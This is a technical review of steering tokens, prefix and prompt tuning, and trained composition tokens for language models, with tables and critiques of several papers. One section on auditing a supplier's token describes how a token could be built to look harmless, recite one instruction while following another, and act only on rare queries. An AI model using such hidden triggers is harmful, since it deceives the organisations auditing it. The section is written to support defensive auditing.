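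In the first experiment, the model's only attention head had learned to give the most attention to the smallest digits. Sorting in descending order requires the most attention on the largest digits, and an added row cannot reverse the order. Retraining all the weights did reverse it, with 85 per cent accuracy. The counting task isn't intrinsically hard either, since a transformer with two layers and two heads can solve it exactly. The model in that experiment had 40 layers but had never learned to count.

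The second experiment suggests how a prefix can succeed. Without one, the model performed each of the four tasks about a quarter of the time, and the output of its attention layer did not show which task it would perform. With a prefix, the outputs formed a separate cluster for each task. Petrov and colleagues think the attention heads prepare all four answers in parallel, and that the shift caused by the prefix determines which one the later parts of the model use.

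Most behaviours in steering research need only this kind of selection. A model that can already write French only has to start doing so, and a model that has learned to refuse requests only has to refuse a particular kind. By the same logic, a token should not be able to teach a model a skill it lacks. Consistent with this, Sastre and Rosá's token failed to convey the details of an invented tower.

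The argument is exact only within one layer. A pull on one layer's output changes the next layer's input, and therefore its attention. Petrov and colleagues show that in two attention layers with nothing in between, the added vector contributes, apart from rescaling, only terms that depend on the content of one position at a time. For example, it could make a head in the second layer give more weight to all numbers, but it could not create a new rule about which words belong together. For deeper networks, they offer reasoning and small experiments but no proof.

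The limits on prefixes also apply to control tokens placed before the prompt, because a prefix can do anything that an input embedding in that position can do. Petrov and colleagues exempt trained embeddings placed after the input. Within any one head, such a token still leaves the proportions among the other rows unchanged, but the direction of its pull in later layers can depend on the question. The theory therefore restricts the tokens of Radevski and colleagues, which follow the prompt, less than those of Peng and colleagues, which precede it. But a token at the end has to work with the prompt as the frozen model has already encoded it.

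*PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes the theory because prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in its experiments, and longer prefixes changed them more. These results are compatible with the formula. A long prefix takes a large share of the total weight and also changes the inputs to later layers. The theorem covers only how the remaining weight is divided among the other rows, in a layer whose input is otherwise unchanged.

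### Theorems that seem to promise more

A year later, Petrov, Torr and Bibi published a result that seems to contradict their earlier one. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024) asks whether a prompt or prefix can change a pretrained model's behaviour arbitrarily. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) summarises their answer as yes. With a suitable prefix, a transformer with a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. For functions that map one sequence to another, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the sequence length.

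The theorem shows that some frozen transformers have this property, but it doesn't show that a given language model is one of them. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, relax the requirement on the transformer by showing that even a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function that meets a mild smoothness condition. They calculate the necessary soft prompt directly by solving systems of linear equations.

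Their construction also makes it clear why such results don't carry over to a single steering token. The prompted network imitates a statistical method called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts the value at a new point $x$ by averaging known examples:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{\sum_j K(x, x_j)\, y_j}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}$$

Each $x_j$ is an example input, $y_j$ is the correct output for it, and $K$ is large when $x$ is close to $x_j$. This is the attention formula in different symbols, with the added vectors as the examples. With many examples, the average can approximate any smooth curve. With only one, $K$ cancels out and the estimate is $y_1$ for every $x$, which is the same fixed pull towards $v_*$ as before. Hsu and Lai find a trade-off between the number of added vectors, their norm and the width of the network. A method that uses one vector per behaviour does not have the many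 added vectors that universality depends on.

In a network with one attention layer, prefixes and input embeddings are equivalent, so Hsu and Lai's theorem also covers input embeddings. In a deep network, only a prefix can set a separate vector for each layer. Li and Liang's experiments suggest that this difference matters in practice, because performance dropped significantly when they trained only the input embeddings.

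Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, also find limits on prompting, but by a different argument. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor that starts with assumptions from its training data and updates them on the evidence in the prompt. Suppose a model has learned to predict coin tosses from training data in which every chance of heads was equally common. A prompt with many tosses, a fifth of them heads, makes it predict as if the coin's chance of heads were 20 per cent. But no sequence of tosses makes it predict as if the coin could be one of two kinds, with a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of heads, because its estimate always has a single peak. Genewein and colleagues conclude that some limits of this kind can be overcome only by changing the weights. Their theory fits written prompts more closely than steering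 tokens, because a trained vector is not evidence that could occur in a text.

### The nearest words

None of this theory reveals what a particular vector does. A simple way to try to find out is to look for the words whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{w}) = \frac{\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{w}}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

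Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

Radevski and colleagues looked up the five nearest vocabulary tokens for each of their steering tokens in Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B. Each language token was nearest to the name of its language, with a similarity of 0.44 to 0.52. Tokens that set a length were nearest to numbers from the instruction, such as "50" and "70". The composition token had no close neighbour.

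These similarities are far above chance, but they may reflect where training started more than what it changed. Radevski and colleagues accept that the trained vectors remain near related words because each one started at the mean of its instruction's embeddings. If an instruction has $n$ tokens whose embeddings are equally long and at right angles to each other, their mean has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each of them. That gives 0.50 for four tokens and 0.45 for five. An instruction such as "Answer in French." has about four, so an untrained vector could already score as high as the trained ones. Separating the effect of training from that of the starting point would require measuring the similarity before training as well, or starting from an unrelated word.

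Even taken at face value, a similarity of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the vector's squared length lies in the direction of "French". The other three quarters could contain something else.

In *Prompt Waywardness* (2022), Khashabi and colleagues found soft prompts that performed a task well even though their nearest words spelled out an arbitrary text the researchers had chosen, which could even describe a contradictory task. A vector's nearest words therefore don't have to match its function, and a developer can choose them.

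### Asking the model

Hewitt and colleagues asked the model what a trained word means, and they call its answer a self-verbalisation. The training examples show the behaviour but never describe it, so the model has to produce a description it was not taught.

The idea came from an informal experiment in which the researchers trained a new word to stand for single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma-3-4B-IT for ten synonyms of it. The model's response gave a made-up definition of the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", followed by ten expressions on that theme, including "no", "absence", "void" and "lack".

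The researchers replaced the trained word in the prompt with "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the mean length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe, for example, ended with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." They also tried this on Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, which had not been part of the training, and its median response fell from 37 sentences to 4.

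Hewitt and colleagues call a word like this a machine-only synonym because people see little connection between "lack" and brevity, but the word has a consistent effect on models. They call the replacement test plug-in evaluation. The test was essential here because Gemma explained the word incorrectly, yet one of the synonyms it proposed worked. On the scale used for the trained words, "lack" closed about 65 per cent of the gap between Gemma's default and the training examples. An odd request alone does not seem to be enough to shorten the answers. In a later test of the same behaviour, Gemma also proposed "record", but answers still averaged 42.8 sentences when the prompt asked for "a record answer".

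One word can convey only limited information, so the researchers also asked Gemma twelve questions about each trained word. They asked for synonyms, a description of the responses, their tone, and an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. To prevent evasive answers, they supplied the first few words of each one. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed the twelve answers into a single instruction, and the researchers replaced the trained word with it.

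The table gives the percentage of the gap that each kind of prompt closed.

| Behaviour | Trained word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
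| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions nearly match the trained words, while the first synonyms close only a quarter of the gap. Much of that quarter comes from "statement", the first synonym for single-sentence answers. The other six average 15 per cent.

The 83 per cent figure overstates how faithful the descriptions are. The description for wrong answers has the highest score in the table, above even the trained word, but it tells the model to reply with a random word or string of characters, avoid complete sentences and include spelling mistakes. The training examples were answers from a strong model that had been asked for factual or other errors. Gibberish also counts as a wrong answer, so the description can score well without matching the behaviour the word was trained to produce. Plug-in evaluation shows that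 a description is enough to cause one measured effect, but not that it is equivalent to the token.

The high scores are weak evidence that a model has insight into its own behaviour, because each question contained the trained word and so could trigger the behaviour as well as a description of it. For example, a flattering reply reveals flattery whether or not the model can describe it. The same problem may affect the word trained for frequent use of "like". Its description specifies a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and mentions "like" only as one of several informal fillers. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have picked up "like" from how often it occurred in Gemma's answers, not from anything Gemma wrote about itself. The descriptions may still be useful.

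The synonyms also seem to reflect the word that training started from. The token for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The token for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", none of which closed more than 5 per cent of the gap. Some machine-only synonyms may therefore come from the starting word and not show how the model represents the behaviour. As with nearest neighbours, training the same behaviour from several different starting words would help to tell which synonyms reflect the behaviour and which reflect the starting word.

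In all these tests, the researchers trained the words inside sentences, where a question such as "What are some synonyms for this word?" is natural. Radevski and colleagues append their tokens to the prompt without any surrounding sentence, and analyse them only through vocabulary neighbours and a two-dimensional plot. It is unclear whether a model could describe such a token equally well.

### Checking a token from someone else

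An organisation can read a supplier's written prompt before using it, but a steering token for Llama-3.1-8B comes as 4,096 numbers and the supplier's description of what they do. The methods above can help check that description, but the researchers developed them on tokens whose purpose they already knew. Hewitt and colleagues knew which behaviour to measure because they had chosen it. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a token causes flattery may not think to test for it.

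A dishonest supplier could make a token even harder to read. The results of Khashabi and colleagues imply that they could train a token so that the words nearest to it look harmless. A token's ability to recite its own system prompt doesn't rule out deception either. Recitation and behaviour have separate training objectives, so in principle a supplier could train the token to recite one text and follow another.

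The attention formula also suggests how a token could stay inconspicuous in ordinary use. A token's score depends on the query, so it might have almost no effect on most requests and a strong effect on a few. In the three-word example, a score of −3 would give the token 0.4 per cent of the weight, and a score of 6 would give it 97 per cent. Questions about the token's meaning might then reveal nothing unusual. None of these experiments tested a token designed to mislead, so it is unknown how difficult it would be to make such a token in practice.

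Because the model's weights are unchanged, the auditor can attribute any difference between the output with the token and the output without it to the token. The auditor can also reuse the self-distillation loss to compare the token with the supplier's written description over a wide range of requests, then inspect by hand the requests where the outputs diverge most. This would catch a description like the one for wrong answers, which has the right effect on a single score but produces different text from the token. It would still miss any behaviour that appears only on requests outside the test.

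When a written description works as well as the token, as it did for flattery and short answers, the organisation can discard the token and use the description, which is simpler.

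## How are several tokens made to work together?

A user who wants a short answer in French needs two steering tokens, but developers usually train each token with no other added vectors in the input. According to the attention formula, the tokens can interfere with each other in two ways.

One is dilution, in which each added token reduces the share of attention that goes to the other tokens and to the question. In the three-word example about penguins, a token with a score of 2 received 40 per cent of one head's attention. Adding a second token with the same score would reduce each token's share to 29 per cent, and adding a third would reduce it to 22 per cent. The question's share would fall from 60 per cent to 43 and then to 33.

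The tokens also mix. From the second layer onwards, the later token's row contains information from the earlier token, so its keys and values differ from those it had in training. The earlier token's row doesn't change, so the order of the tokens can affect the result.

### Earlier attempts with prefixes

Researchers ran into these problems several years before steering tokens, in much smaller models. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, worked with GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million weights. Their prefixes had ten positions, each with its own key and value in every layer. They trained the prefixes for competing attributes, such as positive and negative sentiment, together and added a second loss:

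$$-\ln \frac{p(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')}$$

Here $x$ is a training text, $y$ is its label, and the sum runs over all the labels. The loss falls as the text becomes more probable under the prefix for its label relative to the other prefixes. When the researchers controlled only sentiment, adding this loss raised the share of continuations with the requested negative tone from 65.1 to 79.9 per cent.

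They then controlled sentiment and one of 14 topics at the same time. They either joined separately trained prefixes end to end or trained the prefixes for both aspects together. They used classifiers to check whether each text had the requested sentiment and topic. The table also gives perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent writing.

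| | Negative sentiment | Topic | Perplexity | Positive sentiment | Topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 58.5% | 7.2% | 14.1 | 41.5% | 7.2% | 14.1 |
| Joined end to end | 66.0% | 64.9% | 18.2 | 81.8% | 71.2% | 16.8 |
| Trained together | 81.2% | 76.9% | 41.3 | 88.9% | 73.1% | 38.5 |

Joining the prefixes worked well for topics and for positive sentiment, but the negative prefix improved on GPT-2 without it by only 7.5 points. Training the prefixes together improved all the matches but more than doubled the perplexity. Qian and colleagues consider this increase acceptable, although it is large.

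They also found that the order of the prefixes made no difference. Each prefix has fixed keys and values in every layer, so it cannot absorb information from the others, and attention combines the values in a weighted sum, which is the same in any order. The prefixes still dilute one another.

Trained embeddings that enter only at the input lack this protection. *Tailor* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained such prompts for the smallest GPT-2, with 128 vectors for each attribute, and combined two sentiments with three types of food in restaurant reviews. When two prompts were joined, the attribute whose prompt was closer to the text gained about three points, and the other lost about as much.

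They attributed the problem to a mismatch between training and use. During training, each prompt attends only to itself and always occupies the same positions, but when two prompts are combined, the second also attends to the first and its positions shift. They therefore blocked attention from the second prompt to the first and numbered the positions of both prompts from 1. After these changes, swapping the order of the prompts had no effect on the results.

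That fix needs no training, but Yang and colleagues also trained a connector of 128 vectors, inspired by the word "and", while keeping the attribute prompts and the model frozen. They placed it after both prompts, just before the text. Each training sentence was labelled for only one attribute, so they used a classifier to guess the other and added the matching prompt.

| | Correct sentiment | Correct food | Perplexity |
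|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt at a time | 93.8% | 83.9% | 46 |
| Two prompts joined end to end | 87.9% | 64.5% | 55 |
| With blocked attention and new numbering | 87.5% | 70.1% | 53 |
| With the trained connector | 93.0% | 81.3% | 53 |

With the connector, two prompts together did nearly as well as each one alone, though the text remained less fluent. Yang and colleagues then removed one combination, positive reviews of Mexican food, from the connector's training data. On that combination, the connector's two scores averaged 89.9 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for the method without training and 91.6 per cent for a connector trained on the combination.

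This experiment weakens Radevski and colleagues' claim that generalisation to new combinations through a learned operator is "a property not demonstrated by prior work". Their paper on steering tokens, published in the July 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, does not cite *Tailor*. However, Yang and colleagues tested only one new pair of familiar attributes and left combinations of three or more to future work.

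A third approach limits how strongly each set of vectors can act. *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022) argues that interference between prefixes accumulates as their number grows, because they interact in every attention layer and nothing limits their size. It therefore attaches a trainable gate to each set. Limiting size may not always help. When Hewitt and colleagues penalised large embeddings in their work on neologisms, the score for prompts with two concepts fell.

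### New words in one sentence

A user can combine neologisms by writing "and" between them. In an appendix, Hewitt and colleagues tested this with five separately trained words, using prompts such as "Give me a ~flattery and ~refusal answer". Words trained in only one sentence frame worked fully in that frame when used alone, but closed only 52 per cent of the gap on average when two appeared together. Training the words in many frames raised the average for pairs to 76 per cent.

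In some of the extra frames, the requested answer was "both natural and" the new concept. The new words had therefore appeared next to "and", but never next to each other. The higher score for pairs suggests that the model can apply what it has learned about "and" to vectors that had not appeared together before. But the score is an average of two separate effects, so it doesn't show how many answers fully had both properties.

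The same appendix covers negation. For a prompt such as "Give me a not ~flattery answer", the score is 100 per cent minus the gap closed, so a word that did nothing would score 100. A word trained in one frame scored 76 per cent, so it still moved answers about a quarter of the way towards the concept it was supposed to exclude. Adding negated frames to the training data raised the score to 89 per cent. When the prompt asked for one concept and excluded another, the score was 80 per cent with one frame and 76 per cent with many, so the broader training did not help.

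In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained three words jointly. One stood for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and the third, "likely", for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher average probability than to a reference answer. They chose these concepts because they conflict. For example, a shorter answer tends to contain fewer numbers. When a training answer had several of the properties, they also used it as an example for every combination of the corresponding words.

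The comparison method was few-shot prompting, with five examples of the requested combination in the prompt. Each score is the harmonic mean of the separate success rates for the requested properties.

| Requested properties | Few-shot prompting | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
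| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The new words' advantage over few-shot prompting when all three properties are combined comes entirely from "likely", where they succeeded in 67 per cent of answers compared with 24 per cent. They did much worse on numbers, succeeding in 47 per cent of answers compared with 87 per cent. The ordinary averages of the three rates are almost equal, at 0.51 for the new words and 0.50 for few-shot prompting, but the new words have a higher harmonic mean because their rates are more even.

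The word for numbers succeeded less often when it was combined with other words. Used alone, it succeeded in 97 per cent of answers, compared with 89 per cent with "short", 77 per cent with "likely" and 47 per cent with both. Joint training did not prevent this interference, even though the training data included every combination.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that part of the learned meaning of "likely" came from short answers that were also likely. They argue that the token does more than shorten the text, because only 4 per cent of answers were short when they asked for "numerical" and "likely" together. But only 24 per cent of those answers were likely, compared with 67 per cent when they asked for "likely" alone. Asking only for a short answer produced a likely one even more often, 72 per cent of the time, so "short" and "likely" seem to overlap heavily in meaning.

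### How the composition token learns

Joint training has a practical drawback, since adding a behaviour means training the whole set again. Radevski and colleagues instead train every behaviour token separately and leave the joining to one further vector, the composition token. They train it as follows:

1. They freeze the finished behaviour tokens, along with the model.
2. They give the teacher a question with two written instructions, such as "Answer in Spanish. Use 10 to 50 words."
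3. They give the student the same question followed by the Spanish token, the composition token and the length token.
4. They compare the two sets of probabilities with the distillation loss they used for single behaviours, and adjust only the composition token.

The student's input is therefore $[\mathbf{E}_x, \mathbf{e}_{\text{Spanish}}, \mathbf{e}_{\text{and}}, \mathbf{e}_{10\text{–}50}]$. The two behaviours always come from different categories, such as language and length.

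Freezing the behaviour tokens limits where training can store what it learns. If they could change, the Spanish token might learn separate adjustments for length limits and capital letters, and a newly added behaviour would have no such adjustments. Because training can change only one vector, that vector has to help with every training pair.

It starts as a row of zeros, so that it doesn't favour any one behaviour. This differs slightly from having no row, because its key and value in the first layer's attention formula are zero, so it receives a little attention but adds nothing to the output. Training then has to find a useful direction from scratch.

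Radevski and colleagues also wanted to stop the composition token from becoming a copy of a behaviour token. They therefore added a penalty on its cosine similarity with each of the behaviour tokens in its training set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{b} \left( \frac{\mathbf{e}_{\text{and}} \cdot \mathbf{e}_b}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_{\text{and}} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_b \rVert} \right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$$

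The penalty sums over eleven behaviour tokens and is zero when the composition token is at right angles to all of them. With the default weight $\lambda$ of 0.5, a similarity of 0.3 with each of the eleven would add about 0.5 to the loss, while a similarity of 0.1 would add 0.055.

This constraint leaves the token free to point in most directions. Eleven vectors span at most 11 of the 4,096 dimensions in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, and a random vector would already have an expected penalty of only about 0.003 before weighting. The penalty does not help identify which of the remaining directions would be useful.

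### What counts as unseen

Radevski and colleagues trained the composition token on eleven of the fifteen behaviours. They held back one from each category: German, title case, answers of 70 to 90 words and answers of three sentences. They call these four behaviours unseen because the composition token was not trained on them, but each still has its own token, which they trained on 50,000 examples like the rest. A developer who wants to add a behaviour therefore still has to train a token for it.

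A pair counts as seen if both behaviours are among the eleven, and as unseen if at least one is among the other four. The training data covered every cross-category pair of the eleven, so the test doesn't include the case Yang and colleagues examined, a new pair of familiar behaviours. The nearest equivalent is a combination of three familiar behaviours, which Radevski and colleagues label "seen" although the composition token was trained only on pairs.

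They tested each combination on 1,000 new questions with the tokens in every possible order (two for a pair, six for a triple), which produced more than a million answers per model. An answer counted as correct only if a program found that it showed all the requested behaviours. This measure is stricter than the separate success rates for each behaviour used in the earlier studies.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over all orders. For comparison, the last row gives a rough estimate of the accuracy to expect if adding one token had no effect on the success of another. It is calculated by multiplying the success rates of behaviour tokens used alone, which are 94.7 per cent for the eleven seen behaviours and 83.2 per cent for the four unseen ones.

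| How the tokens are joined | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Seen triples | Unseen triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| With the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| With the composition token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Expected without interference | 90% | 77% | 85% | 72% |

The composition token removes practically all the interference in pairs, including pairs with a behaviour not used in its training. It removes nearly as large a share in triples of behaviours seen in training. In triples with unseen behaviours, it removes about two thirds of the interference, leaving a shortfall of 12 points.

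The yardstick also shows that the drop from seen to unseen pairs is weak evidence about generalisation. The four unseen behaviours are harder even on their own, and written instructions lose 19 points on the same split, although the distinction between seen and unseen pairs doesn't apply to them. Some behaviours also conflict. Radevski and colleagues mention German with title case, because German capitalises all its nouns but not its other words. The yardstick ignores such conflicts, which could account for part of the shortfall in triples.

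The ordinary word "and" requires no training, and on unseen triples it provides about half the benefit of the composition token. Some of that benefit may come from the word's meaning and some from having any familiar token between two trained vectors. A comma or a line break would be a useful comparison, but Radevski and colleagues tested only "and".

The researchers compare the composition token with plain joining on only two Qwen models. For five other models, they report the composition token's results without this baseline, and its accuracy on unseen triples ranges from 18.8 per cent on Gemma3-4B to 39.5 per cent on Llama3-8B. Written instructions also do poorly on these models, so the low scores probably reflect the models' difficulty with meeting several demands at once.

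### Does the order matter?

For each combination, Radevski and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders of the tokens. If putting the French token before the length token succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the reverse order succeeds 74 per cent of the time, the gap for that pair is 6 points. They call the average of these gaps the order variance, although it is based on ranges and is not a statistical variance.

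| How the tokens are joined | Gap for pairs | Gap for triples |
|---|---|---|
| End to end | 25.3 points | 55.8 points |
| With the ordinary word "and" | 12.9 points | 40.7 points |
| With the composition token | 5.3 points | 25.5 points |

The gap between the best and worst orders grows from pairs to triples partly because triples have six possible orders and pairs have only two, and the gap between the best and worst of six results tends to be larger. With 1,000 separate questions for each order, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.5 points for pairs and 4 points for triples. The measured gaps are far larger. The composition token makes order nearly irrelevant for pairs, but a developer would still have to consider it for triples.

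The paper reports two sets of values for this model. The table above uses the set from the main comparison, which is the only one that covers all three ways of joining the tokens. Elsewhere, Radevski and colleagues report lower values for the composition token, 4.1 and 21.2 points, alongside the same accuracies. These may be averages over seen and unseen combinations, since the appendix labels them "both", but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

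The gap must also be read alongside accuracy, because a model that fails in every order has a gap of zero. OLMo-7B has a gap of only 12.3 points for triples, but its accuracy on unseen triples is 28.4 per cent.

One remedy is to pick the best order for each combination. On Qwen3-8B this would raise the accuracy on unseen triples from 59.5 to 70.7 per cent. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic, because Radevski and colleagues chose the best order using the same questions on which they measured its accuracy. A developer would need separate questions for choosing the order and testing it, and the number of orders to compare rises from 6 for three tokens to 24 for four and 120 for five.

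Another way would be to adapt Yang and colleagues' method. If the behaviour tokens could not attend to each other and shared the same position number, their order would not matter. A single composition token could then follow all of them, as the connector does in *Tailor*. This would require changing how the program runs the model, which steering tokens otherwise don't require, and it might remove useful interactions. Radevski and colleagues don't report trying it.

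### Which parts of the training matter?

To find out what makes the composition token work, Radevski and colleagues varied its starting point and tested it with and without the penalty. They ran these tests on the smaller Qwen3-4B and report the results for pairs.

| Starting point | Unseen pairs, no penalty | Unseen pairs, with penalty | Order gap, no penalty | Order gap, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
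| Zero | 66.9% | 69.1% | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| Embedding of "and" | 55.2% | 70.8% | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| Average of the behaviour tokens | 58.4% | 64.4% | 8.6 | 6.2 |

Without a composition token, accuracy on unseen pairs was 49.7 per cent and the gap was 27 points, so every version in the table is an improvement.

All six versions scored between 93.5 and 94.5 per cent on seen pairs. Training can therefore produce composition tokens that do about equally well on seen pairs but differ by more than 15 points on new ones. A developer who tested only seen pairs could not tell a good composition token from a poor one.

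The penalty makes a large difference when training starts from the embedding of "and", and a moderate one when it starts from the average of the behaviour tokens. Both starting points lie in regions that already have a meaning, and the penalty may help training move away from them. The penalty adds only 2.2 points when training starts from zero, the default. The version that starts from "and" has the highest accuracy in the table, but Radevski and colleagues prefer zero because its order gap is smaller.

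They also tried four weights for the penalty, again on Qwen3-4B and with a start from zero.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Unseen pairs | Order gap, pairs | Unseen triples | Order gap, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | 5.3 | 59.8% | 21.7 |
| 0.25 | 65.0% | 5.1 | 53.4% | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.2 | 60.7% | 22.7 |
| 1.0 | 63.9% | 5.0 | 51.3% | 22.3 |

Accuracy on triples varies by more than nine points with the penalty weight, so the results for triples don't support Radevski and colleagues' conclusion that the method is not overly sensitive to this choice. The evidence that the penalty helps is also weak. Removing it lowers accuracy on triples by less than one point compared with the default weight, while weights of 0.25 and 1.0 do much worse than no penalty.

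An effect that goes down, up and down again as the weight increases could be random variation between training runs. The paper's margins of error, at most 0.3 points for the main results, don't show whether it is, because they don't measure how much the results would vary if the same token were retrained with different random seeds.

One setting, a start from zero without the penalty, appears in both tables and gives a hint of how large that variation might be. Its accuracy on pairs is 66.9 per cent in one table and 67.6 per cent in the other, but its order gap is 11.2 points in one and 5.3 in the other. Either the figures come from two training runs and the order gap is unstable, or they come from one run and at least one figure is wrong. In either case, the penalty appears to reduce the order gap only when compared with the higher figure. Compared with the lower one, it makes the gap slightly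 larger.

The evidence that a trained composition token helps is much stronger than the evidence for the particular recipe. The token adds 14 to 21 points on unseen pairs in nearly every version, and the smallest gain is 5.5 points.

### A general operator or a narrower repair?

Radevski and colleagues believe that the composition token has learned the concept of combining behaviours, whatever the behaviours are. The results for unseen pairs are good evidence that it has not memorised its training pairs. But a token could produce the same results by doing something more limited, such as correcting for the mixing that occurs when one trained vector follows another.

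The four unseen behaviours are also similar to the seen ones. German is unseen, but the training set includes Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, and the unseen limit of 70 to 90 words lies between two limits in the training set. When the researchers projected the tokens of Qwen3-14B onto two dimensions, the behaviour tokens formed a tight cluster for each category. An adjustment that works for Spanish and a length limit would probably also work for German and a slightly different limit.

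In the same plot, the composition token lies far from all the clusters. Its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the vocabularies of Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B is only 0.09 to 0.10, barely more than the roughly 0.07 that a random vector would have with its nearest neighbour among 100,000 tokens. Radevski and colleagues take this isolation as evidence that the token has a structurally distinct function.

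The training method provides a simpler explanation. The behaviour tokens started from the embeddings of words, while the composition token started from zero and had a penalty that pushed it away from them. The researchers say they would expect it to be far from ordinary words for these reasons. A vector with no function could end up equally isolated, so the token's position is not evidence of what it does. Training composition tokens without the penalty would be more informative, particularly if they started from several different points and ended up in a similar place.

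#### Training on triples

If the token learned a general rule from pairs, training on triples as well should make little difference. On Qwen3-8B, adding triples raised accuracy from 59.5 to 59.7 per cent on unseen triples and from 83.1 to 85.9 per cent on seen ones, and narrowed the order gap for triples from 21.2 to 15.5 points. On Qwen3-14B, accuracy on unseen triples fell from 68.0 to 63.9 per cent and the order gap widened from 13.9 to 17.3 points.

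Radevski and colleagues see the lower accuracy on the larger model as a further sign that pairs are sufficient to learn the operator. The extra data may instead have made the token fit the seen behaviours too closely, although its accuracy on seen triples also fell slightly. The four-point difference is also smaller than the swings in the experiment with penalty weights, so it may mean very little. The results do show that pairs are about as good as triples for training, which matters in practice because there are far fewer pairs.

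#### Four behaviours

In the hardest test, Radevski and colleagues combined four behaviours. They trained a new token for Qwen3-14B that makes the model wrap its answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. A program accepted the output only if it was valid JSON with "answer" as its single key. They combined this token with tokens for a language, a length or sentence limit, and a style of lettering, or with similar sets from the other categories. They reused the composition token they had trained on pairs.

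Accuracy fell from 76.3 per cent for three behaviours to 53.5 per cent for four, while with written instructions it fell by only about six points. The order gap rose from 14.1 to 60 points. With average accuracy at 53.5 per cent, a gap that large means a typical combination works well in some orders and mostly fails in others. With 24 possible orders, chance would account for about 6 of those 60 points.

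Radevski and colleagues describe the decline as contained and call it "strong evidence of a genuine compositional operator". An accuracy of 53.5 per cent is far higher than one would expect if the tokens had stopped working together. But with four behaviours, the result still depends on the order in which they are given, which would not matter if the composition token worked like "and" in a list of demands.

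However, the experiment increases the number of behaviours and, at the same time, introduces the only one outside the original four categories, JSON output. The JSON token might be hard to combine even with one other token, perhaps because it affects both the first and last characters of the output. Testing it in pairs, and testing four behaviours from the original categories, would show whether the composition token works less well because there are more behaviours or because one is of an unfamiliar kind.

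## Do tokens work better than instructions, activation steering or adapters?

A developer who wants short answers in German can write "Answer in German. Use 70 to 90 words.", so training tokens is worthwhile only if they work better than such instructions. Radevski and colleagues compared the tokens with written instructions and three other methods on the same combinations of behaviours, again counting an answer as correct only if it met every requirement.

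### Results on one model

For the written instructions, the researchers added one sentence per behaviour to the prompt and drew each sentence at random from ten wordings.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a standard form of activation steering. For each behaviour, the researchers collected pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without it. They recorded the model's internal state in layer 10 at the last token of each example, then averaged the differences within the pairs to get a vector for that behaviour. While the model wrote its answer, they multiplied the vector for each requested behaviour by 3 and added them all to the states in that layer.

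They also trained a LoRA adapter for each behaviour, with the same self-distillation loss as the tokens. To combine adapters, they used DARE, which randomly deletes some of each adapter's weights, scales up the rest to compensate and averages the results.

LM-Steer changes only the model's final internal state $h$, from which the model computes its scores for the vocabulary:

$$h' = h + hPQ$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are thin matrices trained for one behaviour. The hybrid method gives the model both the steering tokens and the written instructions.

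The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that were correct. For the methods that don't use the composition token, the unseen combinations are simply harder.

| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Seen triples | Unseen triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| LM-Steer | 18.1% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Merged adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
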